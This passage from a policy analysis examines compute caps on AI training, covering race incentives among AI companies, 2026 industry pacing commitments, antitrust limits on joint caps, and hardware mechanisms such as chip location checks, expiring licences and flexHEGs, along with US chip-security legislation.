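Treaty proposals disagree widely about how high to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give absolute limits on a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms would make up for that thousandfold difference in a little over six years at the slowest rate in the table, and in two and a half at the fastest. Whether anybody can lower the limit therefore matters at least as much as where it starts.

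Companies could agree to lower the limit on a schedule, for example to a third of its previous level every year. But they would have to give up more each time, based on an estimate that any of them could dispute, and each reduction would give them another occasion to leave the agreement. A cap might also change the rate of progress itself. Researchers test many new methods in large experiments, so a tight limit could slow their work. But it would also give them a strong reason to work on efficiency, which would be the main way left to improve a model. Nobody has kept such a cap in place long enough to know which effect is larger.

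### When outsiders can no longer check

A cap that keeps falling eventually reaches a level that nobody can verify. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute level at which a control stops working. They apply the idea to international agreements that would place all AI chips above some threshold under supervision. Such an agreement has to prevent misuse of the chips in supervised facilities, bring newly made chips into those facilities, and find hidden chips.

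They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Supervisors can watch known chips one at a time or, as a last resort, shut down the building, and new chips come from only a few factories. But smaller hidden data centres are harder to recognise. One with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its 2,000-square-metre building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, everything fits inside a 12-metre container.

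Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. They base this on a single open study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence services may do better, but the estimate is for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. With concealment, they think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice.

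Satellites would probably miss a cluster large enough to reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, 1,000 H100s would perform that many operations in less than four months. Detection would also get harder as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 H100s today, it would take 10,000 in about two years if efficiency triples each year, or in ten months if it rises sixteenfold each year.

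If a few large companies agreed to a voluntary cap, any that broke it would probably use the enormous data centres they are already known to own, rather than a secret building. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Outsiders cannot see how the owners use those chips, so checking a voluntary cap would require someone inside the company. Once the compute needed for a dangerous model had fallen far enough, companies that never signed could train one, even if every signatory kept to the cap.

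### Why companies race when they share the danger

A catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it along with everyone else, so it may seem odd that companies need a cap at all. A small example with invented numbers shows why they do. Two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can keep a cap or break it. If both keep it, each has an even chance of winning the market, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to win. If only one breaks it, that company has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent. If both break it, their chances are even again and the risk is 30 per cent. Each company's expected winnings are its chance of leading, times the chance that no catastrophe occurs, times 100:

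| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| **A breaks the cap** | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A does better by breaking the cap whatever B does. It gets 72 instead of 45 if B keeps the cap, and 35 instead of 8 if B breaks it. B reasons the same way, so both break the cap and get 35, when they could have had 45 by keeping it.

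The example changes if speed no longer helps a company win. Suppose a lottery decided who got the market. A company that broke the cap alone would then get 40 instead of 45, and neither would do it. But suppose that breaking the cap also brought in earlier income worth 7. The company would gain 7 and lose only 5 from the extra risk, so it would break the cap, although its rival would lose 5 as well. Gan calls this uncounted loss the hazard externality. (The table also leaves out everyone who owns no share in either company.)

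Gan estimates how much each of these forces matters when three companies race through the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to put into capability research. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving a month before a rival improves a company's odds against that rival by about 8 per cent, and arriving a year earlier multiplies them by 2.5.

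The central calculation concerns one more month of delay. If all *N* companies take a month longer, the total danger over the whole period falls by *V*.

1. One company accounts for only 1/*N* of the danger, so its own delay removes *V*/*N*.
2. The delay costs it *r*, because money that comes later is worth less. It also costs the company κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lost chances of winning, where κ is the advantage from a month's head start and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.
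3. The company accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A rule that slows every company equally doesn't change any company's chance of winning, and the companies together gain from a delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, companies under a common rule would accept a month's delay if it reduced the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 per cent (a fall of 0.0025 on his scale, or at most a quarter of a percentage point of catastrophe risk). A racing company would require a reduction of 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize.

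The results differ enormously between a race and a common rule:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06%, two respond | 35% at the two rivals | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate decisions, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
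| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. That is still a fall of 18 percentage points, which would be well worth having, but Gan's formulas imply that the company would arrive about four years after its rivals and that its chance of the prize would drop from a third to about 1 per cent. Even after counting its better chance of survival, it would be about a fifth worse off than in the race, while its rivals would be about twice as well off. A promise to stay at the common level would not hold in this model, because each company could gain by speeding up again.

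The figures depend on strong assumptions. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing companies put half their compute into research. The contest looks so important partly because Gan's method attributes to it whatever the other forces don't explain. It accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed before the hazard externality, but only 39 per cent if it is removed afterwards. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, these shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent. The common rule that does so well is also close to a complete halt, at 0.06 per cent of compute. A common limit of 10 per cent, which companies seem more likely to sign, leaves a 52 per cent chance of catastrophe.

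More important for a voluntary cap, the companies in the model choose once and cannot react to each other later. Real companies could agree to stay under a cap as long as the others did, and go back to racing if one cheated. This can work if each company cares enough about the future and can see what the others are doing before it falls too far behind. Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change the results, and that a company would still benefit from a secret advance. The case for voluntary caps therefore depends heavily on whether companies can observe each other's research.

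In theory, companies could remove the advantage of being first if they all published their capability findings immediately. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and hold some work back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### What companies agreed to in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, says much as Gan does that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the letter only asks the government to support work on pacing tools. It doesn't propose a limit or commit the signatories' employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing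 such tools before the government gets involved.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further. Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His first step was for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

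Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This came closer to a compute cap than any other 2026 proposal. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that he suggested companies might limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, and their use of AI to improve AI. But he gave no figure for compute, and nobody agreed to one.

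Other company leaders quickly supported him. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not restrain research, which is the part of AI development that a compute cap is supposed to slow. President Trump rejected the slowdown altogether.

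On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes, although it mentions that governments might later turn the steps into law.

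Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because a company gains just as much from speed as before. The accord could still make the race less dangerous. In his model, if audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the companies would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, and it would fall further without the increase in capability research. The model probably exaggerates that increase, because it ignores the income from customers that real companies need to pay for their chips. The larger uncertainty is whether audits would increase safety research that much, since the accord sets no minimum.

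By the end of November, companies had carried out some of this. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic's agreement with METR dates to October. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. He welcomes the access they have given, but says they also have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. This would matter a lot for a compute cap, because an evaluator would have to see the records of every large training run, which are among the things a company least wants rivals to see.

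Anthropic also delayed its next model and introduced its 14-day wait. The wait is a very short R&D-model lag, a rule that AI research may use only models of at least a certain age. It limits which models researchers use, not how much compute they use. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of models, and the waits would then total 84 days. The real delay would be even shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

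Outsiders have trouble confirming even these modest steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the wait. The blogger still believes that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A listed company that put a compute cap in its financial filings would therefore give outsiders somewhat more reason to trust it than if it announced the cap in a blog post.

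Since then, the leading companies seem to have moved further away from compute caps. In his second essay, Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He names no thresholds and wants a government agency to set them. UA.News reports that a few hours after the essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Unlike compute caps, limits on capability don't weaken as algorithms improve, but they require testing for dangerous capabilities in time, which is difficult.

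### Would a joint cap be legal?

A company is free to cap its own compute, but an agreement among competitors to do so raises the same antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett saw in joint pauses. American courts have two ways of deciding whether such an agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output fall into this group if the agreement's only purpose is to suppress competition. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think the choice between these rules would decide a case about an agreement to slow AI development. A court could see such a promise as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and if it applied the *per se* rule, hardly any safety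 argument would save the agreement.

The agreement's wording and structure would therefore matter. The firm contrasts an agreement to slow capability development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it contains no cap. A cap on the research share of compute might be easier to defend than a cap on total chips. Companies would respond by moving compute from research to customers, as Gan notes, so people could get more use out of today's models while they waited longer for better ones. He also cautions that his model leaves out prices and demand, so he cannot conclude from it that customers would be better off.

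The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that work together. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures and groups that develop standards under the rule of reason, which means a court weighs the evidence and can still find against them. A shared laboratory for safety tests or a common method of measuring training compute seems to fit these categories fairly well, but a promise by each company to train less fits them poorly. Holland & Knight call the existing safe harbours partial and advise companies to involve the government and possibly seek new legislation. A law firm that Gan cites says that even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

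Amodei recognised the problem in September, saying that some forms of coordination would require government support, and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of inviting evaluators, which each company can do on its own. It is less true of a cap on compute, because Gan's results suggest that a company acting alone gives up most of its chance at the prize and gets about a quarter of the benefit.

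Antitrust law also protects people against a real danger here, that a limit on compute could shield established companies from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help these companies at the expense of newcomers, who could not afford to meet the same rules. A fixed compute cap might do the opposite, by stopping the leaders while smaller companies caught up, but a cap on each company's share of research, or one based on its present size, would tend to keep the leaders ahead. Changing the cap's design would not remove the conflict between slowing the race and protecting competition. In Gan's model, two racing companies put 11 per cent of their compute into research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent. Fewer competitors would therefore mean a slower race, but the purpose of antitrust law is to prevent companies from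 reducing competition.

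## Can the chips themselves carry the limit?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip. Such mechanisms could make a compute cap easier to check, because auditors would depend less on a company's own records. They could also do some of an inspector's work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a comparison with nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a facility has enriched its uranium. But a computation leaves no physical trace, so a visitor to a data centre cannot tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one.

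Two studies from 2024 did much to define the options. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses location checks and operating licences. A study by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation also describes licences and limits on linking chips into large clusters. In 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposed a programmable device that could implement all of these measures and others.

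How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who might attack it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish attackers who spend little and fear being caught, such as an American technology company, from those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, such as a shell company with a secret customer. Attackers who spend heavily and don't care who finds out, mostly states, are the hardest to stop. A mechanism that works well under domestic law may therefore fail in a treaty between rivals.

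| Mechanism | What it reveals | What it can stop | Does it exist? | Which chips it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing by itself | Yes, as software | Offline chips and chips without a secure identity |
| Signed usage record | How much a chip has computed, and perhaps what | Nothing by itself | Only in part | Chips without a secure meter |
| Expiring licence | Whatever the owner must report to renew it | Any use after it expires | No, though current chips might support a weak version | Chips without a licence check |
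| Cluster limit | Nothing | Large training runs | Only as slower links between chips | Chips already sold without it |
| Programmable guarantee | Answers to agreed questions | Whatever the agreed rules forbid | No | Chips without the device |

None of these mechanisms covers chips whose maker refuses to take part. Most of them also rely on digital signatures. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses the key to add a code to every message it sends. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. But an attacker who copied the secret key could use another machine to impersonate the chip, so the scheme depends on protecting the key.

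### Finding a chip by timing its replies

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip must be nearby. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how regulators could use this:

1. They set up servers at known locations, called landmarks.
2. A landmark sends the chip a message that it could not have predicted.
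3. The chip signs the message and returns it.
4. The landmark measures the round trip. It repeats the measurement and keeps the shortest time, which contains the least delay from traffic on the network.
5. The regulators convert that time into a maximum distance and combine the results from several landmarks.

In fibre-optic cable, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *R* milliseconds, the signal travels one way in *R*/2 milliseconds, so the chip is at most *R*/2 × 200 = 100*R* kilometres away. Some connections, such as radio links, are faster, but none can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip cannot be more than 150*R* kilometres away over any connection.

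Suppose a chip's owner has registered it in Seoul, and regulators use a landmark there to check that the chip isn't in the Chinese port of Qingdao, about 600 kilometres away.

| Measured round trip | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance over any link | Could the chip be in Qingdao? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
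| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |

The landmark needs a reply in less than 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao with certainty. This is harder near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad.

A smuggler can easily slow a reply down, but that only makes the chip look further away. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit. If a reply comes too late, regulators conclude only that the owner hasn't shown that the chip is outside restricted countries. Checking replies against a limit is much easier than locating a chip that could be anywhere. An owner could shift a location estimate by hundreds of kilometres by manipulating the timing for some landmarks more than others.

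Many honest owners would also fail the test, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. It also reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Over fibre, that time gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the reply could have come from anywhere. IAPS thinks perhaps more than half of the chips that really were nearby would fail if regulators used the stricter limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

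Regulators can reduce these errors with more landmarks and repeated measurements. A separate, unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends measuring over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious results persist. It cites research that located computers in Europe to within 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to find a particular building.

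IAPS estimates that the check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide and that Nvidia would only have to update its chips' firmware, the software that controls the hardware directly. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach inside data centres.

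A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent computing power in Malaysia, and every chip involved will pass the location check. The check itself might not withstand a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that current chips may not protect their secret keys from someone who can take the chips apart.

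### Records that a chip signs

To check a compute cap, auditors have to know how much each chip has computed. A meter on the chip could count its operations and sign the total at regular intervals. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1,000 H100s would take 116 days and add about 10²² operations to each meter. If the auditors had records from every chip, a company could not hide the run by splitting it between data centres.

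But a total doesn't show what the chips were doing. A thousand chips answering customers' questions for 116 days could produce much the same readings. Auditors would need further evidence, such as signed snapshots of a model during training, from which they could repeat small parts of the run and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the main advantage of on-chip mechanisms as their ability to give direct access to the code and data while keeping both confidential, whereas cameras, power meters and interviews only let an outsider infer what the chips are doing.

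Auditors could check whether chips are in use even without a meter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send a small computing task to randomly chosen chips. A chip that returns the answer late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets but leaves unclear what the chip is being used for.

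Nvidia's newer chips already provide part of what a signed record of a chip's work requires. They support attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but attestation does not record the work itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility, classes on-chip metering and proof of training as still in research and development. Across the 20, it finds that the mechanisms available today mostly serve monitoring and administration, while those a treaty would most need are not ready.

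### Licences that run out

A licence can stop a chip as well as report on it. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, which it can check without a permanent connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes licences that each allow a chip a limited amount of computation. When the chip has used it up, the owner has to ask a central authority for more. The authority could start a pause by no longer renewing licences, and every chip would stop within one licence period.

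The authority could also make renewal depend on a signed usage record, a location check, or proof that a limit on the chip still works. This would give owners a strong reason to cooperate without anyone having to visit.

The length of the licence determines how much an owner can do after breaking the rules. If *N* chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 10¹⁰/*N* seconds:

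| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours |

The owner of 10,000 chips with 30-day licences could finish the run well before the licences expired. The authority would have to renew licences about once a day to prevent this on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Shorter licences would make cheating harder but make every honest user more dependent on the authority.

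Current chips might support a simple version through a firmware update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it very unlikely that this would withstand tampering by a state. Security cameras and other tamper detection could make it more effective, but they require access to the building, which would bring back some of the inspectors the licence was supposed to replace.

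### Keeping clusters small

The chips in a frontier training run exchange results constantly. The RAND study's other proposal, called a fixed set, would limit training by restricting this exchange. Each chip could communicate at full speed with a small group of other chips chosen in advance, but not with chips outside the group. The owner could still run finished models, because that needs far fewer chips at a time, and nobody would have to collect any information.

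The size of the group sets the limit. At the same speed as before, a group of 256 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about 45 days. Nobody can lower a limit fixed in the hardware once the chips are sold, so this mechanism would weaken just as a fixed compute cap would.

Nvidia has sold a milder version of this, the H800, which it designed for the Chinese market with slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which shows that engineers can work around slow links. It doesn't test a true fixed set, because the H800 didn't cap the size of a cluster. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken a fixed set too, and Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would undermine his whole approach.

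### A device that can enforce new rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would allow rules to be chosen later instead of fixing one in advance. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposed the idea. The AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which could check a claim about the chip's work and sign the answer. With suitable firmware, the guarantee processor could also block any computation that broke a set of rules.

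Suppose two countries agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The guarantee processors in a cluster would jointly count the FLOP used in each run. They could then sign a statement that the run had stayed within the limit, without revealing the model, the data or the training method. If the countries had also agreed on enforcement, the processors would halt the run at the limit. When better algorithms made 10²⁵ FLOP too high a limit, the countries could agree on a lower one and update the firmware.

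*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists several other uses, including location limits and tests of a model's capabilities that would keep both the model and the test questions secret. Such tests would suit a conditional pause, since Alaga and Schuett wanted the questions for one to be kept secret.

All this depends on an enclosure and firmware that rival intelligence services cannot defeat, even with years of physical access. Nobody has shown that this is possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and says they will probably be hard to reduce because some are inherent in high-performance chips. A device that failed undetected could be worse than none, because the other side would rely on its signed statements and stop looking for other evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*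 still lists flexHEGs among four mechanisms that most deserve near-term research funding, along with metering, proof of training and hardware licences.

New chips also leave the old ones in place, and none of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI count has such a device. If total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a single company, these chips would supply only about 6 per cent of it after two years, but 10,000 of them could still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days. An agreement that relied on new chips would therefore still depend on finding hidden old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to reach its enforcement breaking point first.

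### What Congress and Nvidia have adopted

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, aims to stop chip smuggling to China and would not limit training anywhere. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither location tracking nor a means of disabling chips remotely, and that the bill let the Secretary of Commerce waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

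The committee's text leaves the method open, though press reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the clause that allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to decide which to require. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, defends the audit option because it would cover data centres that have no internet connection.

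The bill also does not require the more coercive mechanisms. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause from the 2025 text that rules out reading the law as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence that would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Nvidia had demanded chips with no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking was possible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia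 did not comment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an earlier successful demonstration of delay-based checks with H100s, which is consistent with Foster's account.

By early December 2026 the chip bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip bill, as it stood then, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

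On 30 November 2026, before the vote, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence. When the software was still optional, Wccftech reported that it showed the country where a chip was operating and contained no kill switch. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free for customers.

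A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess where chips are. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits, or when the requirement will start. The software works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but supports attestation only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

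Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will continue physical inspections after delivery and has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. This is a start on tracking chips, but it doesn't measure or limit training runs.

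A location check doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad, and neither the software nor the bill covers this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such rentals on 16 November. Such a rule requires cloud companies to know who their customers are, and no mechanism on the chip can identify them.

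American rules also don't cover Chinese chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that they could encourage buyers to choose Chinese chips instead. He compares the bills to the strict satellite export rules that Congress passed in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth is weak evidence against location checks in particular, because limits on selling American chips to China are a much more likely cause. But it does show why an American mechanism alone could not slow AI everywhere. China would have to put similar functions in its own chips, and each government would have to trust hardware that the other had designed.

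### Who holds the switch?

Hardware mechanisms can reduce some kinds of coercion. A location check replaces many visits by inspectors, and IAPS stresses that it lets owners support claims about their chips without opening their data centres to constant surveillance. A flexHEG could confirm that a country had kept to a limit without exposing its research. Both would make monitoring less burdensome in a deal between rivals. If a limit failed, refusing a licence would be far better than the strikes on data centres that the MIRI draft allows, because nobody would die and the authority could restore the chips the next day.

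That convenience is also a danger, because a government that would never bomb a data centre on weak evidence might switch one off. Chips that train models also run services for hospitals, banks and armies, and a state that suddenly lost those services could treat the shutdown as an attack. Whoever controls the licences could also threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute or silence a critic. If the licensing authority were American, countries that had bought chips in good faith would need Washington's approval for as long as they used them.

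The switch could also be misused. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences and secretly end the slowdown. Disrupting the authority could stop renewals, and honest users everywhere would lose the use of their chips as their licences expired. Longer licences would give the authority more time to recover, but they would also give cheats more time before their licences ran out.

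Dividing control among several parties helps with some of this. Belfield discusses multiparty control of chips as a way to distribute a veto. Suppose five parties each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures. A thief then has to steal three keys to forge a licence, and three parties have to refuse to sign before they can stop anyone's chips. If a licence needs four signatures, forging one takes four keys, but two refusals can block it. In general, when a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures, forging one takes *k* keys and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Raising *k* therefore makes forgery harder but blocking easier, unless more parties also receive keys.

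With only two rivals, there is no good number of signatures to require. If both the United States and China had to sign every licence, either could shut down the other's chips. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips without limit.

A less powerful switch would avoid much of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a form of offline licensing that would let the verifier see when an owner broke the rules but not stop them. IAPS suggests slowing a suspicious chip's links until its owner explains the situation, which would hamper a large training run but still allow much ordinary use. Either option would make a breakout easier than a full shutdown would, but a false alarm would do much less harm. Connecting location checks to an automatic shutdown would be reckless while they still fail so many honest owners.

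### Acting on what the chips report

A mechanism that cannot turn chips off depends on somebody being willing to respond. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, shows how slow that response can be. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after the company became part of a public scandal.

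Location software might have given the agents better evidence, but they were already suspicious enough to investigate. The delay came afterwards, when officials had to decide whether to act against an important customer of one of America's most valuable companies. A government that had promised a rival government it would hold back its own companies would face the same conflict, with more money at stake.

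The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a credible tip would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days. This deadline would clearly improve export control, but it would still be slow for a limit on training, because 2,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days.

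## Can ordinary domestic regulation slow AI by degrees?

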